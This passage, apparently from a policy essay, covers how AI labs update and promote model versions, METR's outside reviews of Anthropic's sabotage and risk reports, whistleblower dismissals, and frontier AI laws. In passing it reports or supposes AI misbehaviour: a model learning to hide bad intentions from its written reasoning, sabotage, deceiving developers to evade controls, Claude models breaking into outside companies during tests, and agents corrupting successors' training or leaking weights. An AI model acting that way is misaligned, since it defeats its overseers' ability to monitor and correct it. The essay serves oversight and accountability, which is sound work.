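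They describe three ways this can happen. The relevant information may not have been recorded, the user may be unable to get it in time, or it may be too technical or abstract to use. They don't recommend disclosing every change, because people would ignore a flood of minor notices. But telling users nothing leaves them relying on outdated habits, and stopping all updates would leave a system less and less suited to changing conditions. They propose setting thresholds and telling each group of users only about changes large enough to affect how that group should rely on the system.

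Suppose an engineer has an agent clean up old files. Version 1 asks before 98% of deletions in shared folders, so the engineer has stopped checking its work there. Version 2 asks before 80%. If the agent makes 50 such deletions a week, the number it makes without asking rises from one to ten. A release note describing this as "fewer unnecessary interruptions" would be accurate and easy to find, and the engineer would probably welcome the change.

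The example supports the main argument, since the engineer's habit was reasonable with version 1 and is risky with version 2. It also suggests that users don't need a deep explanation. Perhaps nobody at the lab knows why retraining changed the behaviour, but the engineer needs only one sentence: "In shared folders, this version deletes without asking in 20% of cases, up from 2%." Ferrario and Hatherley require only enough understanding to recognise the difference and act on it, not a complete causal account.

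The proposed thresholds are harder to get right. If shared-folder deletions make up 1% of the agent's actions and nothing else changes, the overall rate of asking falls by only 0.18 percentage points. A rule that reported changes of two points or more in the overall rate would miss this. Labs would have to set thresholds for each kind of work, with the lowest ones for actions that are hard to undo. They would also have to ask users which habits they have formed.

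### The cost of staying on an old version

Pinning a model version protects users from faults introduced in later versions, but it also keeps them on a version whose existing faults haven't been fixed. FINOS tells banks to watch pinned versions for newly discovered vulnerabilities, but a customer that finds one usually can't repair the model. It has to wait until it has completed its own checks on the next version. Mythos 5.2's much better result in the weakened-sandbox test suggests that some of the fixes in new versions are large.

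Suppose a pinned version has a known fault that causes four incidents a week. Its successor fixes that fault, but there is a 10% chance that it has a serious new one, which would cause 100 incidents before anyone withdrew the successor.

| Policy | Incidents while waiting | Expected incidents from a new fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch at once | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| One-week check that catches half of new faults | 4 | 5 | 9 |
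| Three-week check that catches 90% | 12 | 1 | 13 |

The short check is slightly better than the others here. If a new fault would cause 1,000 incidents, the three-week check is best, with 22 expected incidents against 54 for the short check and 100 for an immediate switch. So a lab shouldn't use the same waiting period for a chat assistant and for an agent with access to its servers. While it waits, the lab can often reduce incidents from the known fault by switching off whatever that fault depends on. If web pages can hijack the pinned version, for example, staff could turn off its browsing until the longer check is done.

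Contracts should treat safeguards differently from weights. FINOS wants contracts that bar suppliers from forcing updates on a working system. That rule is sensible for weights but would be dangerous for a classifier that blocks a newly discovered attack. When Anthropic trained another classifier in June to stop the technique that Amazon's researchers had found, customers who used a contractual right to keep the old one would have remained vulnerable to it. A better contract would let the provider tighten safeguards immediately and tell customers afterwards.

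Labs should give notice before they loosen a safeguard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a retrained classifier that blocks far fewer harmless biology questions than the one at launch. Anthropic consulted experts, verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, and announced the change. But the model's name stayed the same, so a customer that had relied on the stricter classifier when approving the model would have to read the announcement to know to test it again.

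A pin should also have an end date before the provider's retirement date, because a customer can go back to the old version only while it still runs. Someone using Opus 4.5 could plan to switch by 8 January, which would leave two weeks to return to it if the replacement causes problems.

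## Outside review and legal duties

A lab's own staff gather the evidence for promoting a model and approve the promotion. An outsider who wants to check the decision has to see the same evidence early enough to change the result. Outside reviewers have seen a good deal of Anthropic's evidence since 2025, but usually after the model was in wide use.

### The 2025 sabotage review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage important work, partly as practice for obligations Anthropic expected to face later. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

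METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. The reviewers read the unredacted report, the internal review and samples from Anthropic's alignment tests. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability.

One of those assumptions concerned the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, which would wrongly reassure people who read its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. METR's request for details led the company to look again, which it might never have done otherwise. It found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report.

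An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor problems, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 could have misaligned aims simple enough to act on without reasoning about them in writing. METR thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, but that reason becomes weaker as new models become more capable.

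METR had to take much of what it learned on trust. It wanted to question employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, but had interviewed only one when it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for its models. The review was therefore a good test of Anthropic's reasoning, but it would have been poor at detecting a lab's attempt to mislead its reviewers.

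METR's review came too late to affect the release of Opus 4. The model had been public since 22 May 2025, METR began its official review on 20 August, and the results came out on 28 October.

### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this argument mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines how Anthropic ran the survey.

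The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the results would have looked the same whether all 16 people put the chance at 40% or at zero. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to help rule the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

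Five participants at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of those conversations. Following up only the answers that imply a higher risk can bias a survey even if nobody is pressured.

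METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months with no credible reports that it had automated a risky field of research. An internal model such as Model 2 has no record of public use, so a reviewer would need to run its own tests or get much more data from the lab.

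METR also objected in its review that a model could greatly speed up AI progress without replacing every researcher, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic's November finding that it had met its threshold was about the pace of progress, so METR had been right about this gap six months earlier.

When METR published the review on 8 May, Anthropic's staff had been using early versions of the much stronger Mythos Preview for ten weeks. The review doesn't apply to that model. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 more quickly, within about a month. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

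### When Anthropic must accept a review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which GovAI calls a very high bar. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide whether a report meets this definition.

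Because a review is required only when a model is highly capable and its report is heavily redacted, Anthropic could redact most of a report on a slightly weaker model without triggering one. It could also avoid a review of a highly capable model's report by publishing nearly all of it. The second exemption makes some sense because the public can then examine the report. But the public can't question staff, and in 2025 METR uncovered information missing from the draft by asking questions.

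Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand a review of any Risk Report. The Next Web reported after the August Risk Report that the Trust had not used this power. Anthropic deserves credit for mostly inviting METR in voluntarily, but it can also stop doing so.

The November finding may make outside review mandatory. Anthropic could argue that it still has no highly capable model, since it based the finding on expected future models and judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. But its plans for this threshold include Risk Reports subject to review by at least one outside party. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one. Anthropic should treat outside review of that report as mandatory, because otherwise a rule meant for this threshold would not apply just after the company announced it had met the threshold.

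Even when outside review is mandatory, it starts after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the Risk Report. The reviewer receives the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and then has 30 days to comment, so the public may get an outside opinion more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic is trying to have the outside review happen before the board's, and says it may require this later.

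The rules on independence are better. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, the Trust must approve them, and they can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. The voluntary reviews had weaker terms. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review in May and the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it did neither. Companies have since accepted less control. Those that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from labs' internal AI use, had no right to approve its publication. METR still warns that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

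METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But the labs give it free use of their models, which it needs for its research, and they decide whether to give it access again. That dependence could make even an honest reviewer selective about which disagreements to pursue.

### Evidence that only the reviewer can see

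From mid-August to late October 2026, METR had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, far more access than it had for its earlier reviews. It saw test scores for unreleased models and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, at least on well-specified tasks. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

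The public can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could still state their main conclusions, and they published a table showing which important evidence they could and couldn't discuss.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, which would increase the risks. This is a fair reason to keep training methods out of a public document, but a much weaker one for withholding them from a second reviewer or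 a regulator, who could check METR's reading in private.

A second opinion would have been useful here, since METR's researchers disagreed about some of the evidence. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on forecasts. As Zinner points out, METR couldn't share some material, including forecasts for future models, so readers can't assess the grounds for that conclusion.

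### The OpenAI dismissals

Reviewers depend on employees who can tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". In the Associated Press report, which covers both sides, OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

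The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A lab has to protect some information even from a trusted evaluator, and an employee could break a reasonable rule with good intentions. Whichever account is correct, other employees will probably be more careful about what they tell METR, which may make the next review worse. A lab could reduce the damage by agreeing in writing with the evaluator on what staff may share, and by giving staff someone outside their management to ask when they are unsure.

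California law offers only partial protection in such cases. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, bars large developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients of these protected reports.

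### What three laws require

None of the three main laws on frontier models requires a lab to get a regulator's approval before it promotes a version. They mostly require companies to write down how they manage risk, follow what they wrote and report certain things. Anthropic keeps its scaling policy separate from the documents it uses to comply with laws such as SB 53.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
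|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Does internal use count? | Yes, for risk management and confidential summaries | Yes, on similar lines | Partly, and the boundary is unclear |
| What change triggers a new report? | Release of a new or "substantially modified" model | Much the same | A change that materially undermines the earlier case for accepting the risk |
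| Who receives it? | The public, and the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public, and an office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for the main report | By release | By release | By release, with a short extension in some cases |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

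SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also explain how they review their safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively internally.

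A company that doesn't follow its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives the labs' own promises some legal force. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have these duties. A company can also write a vague framework that is easy to comply with.

The public report is due when a developer makes a new or substantially modified model available to others, not when only its staff use the model. Under the law, each developer explains in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial, so a lab largely chooses which new versions require a report. A large developer also sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The public doesn't get these summaries. On a three-month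 schedule, a lab could start using a version internally and replace it 11 weeks later without sending a summary in between.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Deceiving the developer to get around controls counts only if the model does it outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The incidents in which Claude models broke into outside companies during cybersecurity evaluations would probably not have qualified, because nobody was physically hurt and Anthropic found no wider aim behind the models' actions.

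New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law. The main differences are New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its new office, which will oversee large developers and publish annual reports. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models mostly depend on whether a company has placed a model on the European market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation, also excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It's unclear how this applies to an agent that writes most of the code for a lab's commercial products. In a commentary on the Act, Pistillo considers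 how its rules could apply to internal deployment, but a lab could reasonably argue that they don't cover a model like Model 2.

Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, a lab must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. It must update the report if it has reason to believe its earlier justification no longer holds, for instance because of further training, new tools or a change in how people use the model. If the lab made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. This update requirement is the best of the three triggers for promotion decisions, because it covers the model's configuration and use as well as its weights. Its main weakness is that it is tied to the released product.

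Kwon and Casper's January 2026 paper on internal deployment identifies three gaps in the American and European rules of 2025. It is unclear which internal systems the rules cover, one-time checks miss later changes to the systems, and regulators know much less about them than the companies do. Better definitions would help with the first gap. Closing the other two requires someone outside the company to keep checking the systems it runs internally, which none of these laws provides for.

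### Lighter checks for similar models

Under the EU Code, signatories must normally bring in qualified independent evaluators before release, unless they can't find any. They don't have to for a given risk if a comparison shows that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model", meaning one whose risks the lab has properly assessed and found acceptable. The lab must still assess the new model.

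To pass, the new model must not create any materially different way for the harm to happen. It must score no higher than the reference model on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The lab must also be unaware of any difference in the models' abilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

Anthropic used a similar form of argument for Claude Opus 4.8, saying it was weaker than Mythos Preview and so needed no new expert trials for biological weapons. That argument would have had some trouble passing this test. Opus 4.8 did far better than Mythos Preview in the DNA-screening exercise, and Anthropic would have had to show that its grading script caused the difference. Opus 4.8 was also released to everyone rather than to selected partners, so many more people could misuse it.

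The condition about propensities is the hardest to meet honestly. Retraining often changes a model's habits in ways that quick benchmarks don't measure, and the Code counts only differences the lab knows of, so a lab that tests less will know of fewer. The exemption therefore makes most sense for dangerous skills, where a weaker model usually carries less risk, and little sense for sabotage or recklessness unless the lab has also run a new alignment assessment.

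### Approval before promotion or disclosure afterwards

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that private companies shouldn't decide alone what is safe enough when everyone bears the risk. It calls for government, academia and civil society to help set and oversee the limits. The strongest reason to require approval before a lab promotes a model internally is that some harm can't be undone. An honest report three months later is of limited use if an agent has already corrupted its successor's training or leaked the company's weights.

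Disclosure also depends on the lab noticing what it has to disclose. Zinner reports that Anthropic added a sentence to its securities filing on 2 November, admitting that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration in its development only afterwards. Anthropic also didn't find the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August. An approval process would have made Anthropic show that its monitoring worked before it widened access, though the process wouldn't have revealed either problem by itself.

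The case against requiring government approval is mostly practical. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access customer by customer. Officials had no defined standard for what would make the model safe to release. Hashim still thought it good that the government was acting, and expected more orderly rules to follow. But without a standard, a company can't know what evidence to prepare, and officials may approve a bad model or delay a good one. The order also covered only public release, not OpenAI's own use of the model.

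There aren't enough reviewers either. Anthropic released a new model about every three weeks between April and July 2026. If each had needed an 11-week review like METR's, about four reviews would have been running at any time for Anthropic alone, not counting internal snapshots. The review of Claude Opus 5 would have ended at about the time Opus 5.5 was ready to replace it. The labs also hire many of the people who could do this work. Hashim reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in fields such as economics or philosophy.

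*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends a looser approach, in which companies adopt imperfect rules early and keep improving them. Karnofsky later co-wrote Anthropic's sabotage report, so he has a stake in this approach. But METR's reviews partly support him. In May, METR criticised a survey of 16 people and recommended measuring the inputs to research progress. By November, it had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Nobody would have learned as much by waiting for a mature method. The approach works less well when the first mistake could be irreversible. Also, a lab that judges its own progress can keep improving its reports without ever refusing to trust a model with more sensitive work.

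A sensible rule would require outside approval for a few changes in access level and only disclosure for the rest. For example, a lab might need approval before it first lets any model run large-scale research unattended or change the systems that monitor that model. The reviewer would approve the limits on the work, the tests each new version must pass and the shutdown procedure. A new version could then take over if it passed those tests, and the lab would send the reviewer the results within a few days. After a failed test, a serious incident or the introduction of a new kind of tool, the lab would need the reviewer's approval again before continuing the work.

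If each lab needs two 11-week reviews a year for this access level, one team could handle two labs. A team would be faster if it already worked inside the company. McCandlish says that embedded outside evaluators are part of Anthropic's commitment to slowing the frontier. They could see unredacted evidence without sending it anywhere, but they would also get to know the staff, come to rely on the company's goodwill and perhaps want jobs there. Someone other than the lab should therefore pay and rotate them, and they should be able to report a disagreement directly to a regulator without the lab's permission.
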